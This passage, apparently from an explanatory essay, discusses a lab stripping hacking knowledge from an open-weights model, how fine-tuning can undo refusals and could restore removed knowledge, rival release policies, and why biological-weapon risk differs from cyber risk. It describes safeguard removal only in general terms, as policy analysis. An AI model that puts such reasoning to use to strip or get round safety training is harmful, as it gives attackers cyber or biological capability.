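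Someone might be able to restore what Moonshot removed. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, often undoes a model's refusals easily because the model still has the ability. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, since somebody has to collect suitable material and pay to train a model with nearly three trillion parameters. Few novices could do that, but a single capable group could do it and share the result, just as one programmer can write an exploit for everyone else. An agent might also find some of the missing information online as it worked. It is unclear whether fine-tuning would recover the full 9.5 points.

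Attackers may not bother, because by Moonshot's figures DeepSeek's model already scored higher than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the threshold model, a second tool that requires the same skill adds no attackers, so weakening one tool removes none if an equally easy one remains. Moonshot's approach would have more effect if its rivals copied it. Z.ai instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model. That gave defenders some warning, but organisations typically take about a month to patch half of their vulnerable machines.

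### Which limits apply to biology?

People sometimes extend the argument from precedent to models that could help someone make a biological weapon. In both fields, few people want to cause such harm, and instructions alone are not enough. But the physical work is a much greater obstacle in biology. Somebody has to obtain materials and handle them correctly, and a failed experiment may set them back weeks, while a hacking agent can try another website for about $4.

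Other limits are weaker in biology. Many people are safe from hackers because robbing them wouldn't be profitable, but that doesn't protect them from someone who wants to kill. A low success rate is also much less reassuring when one success could start a pandemic. A software company can often release a patch within weeks, but Amodei points out that developing and distributing defences against a new virus takes years even in the best case. A slow rise in the number of hackers would therefore be little comfort about biological weapons.
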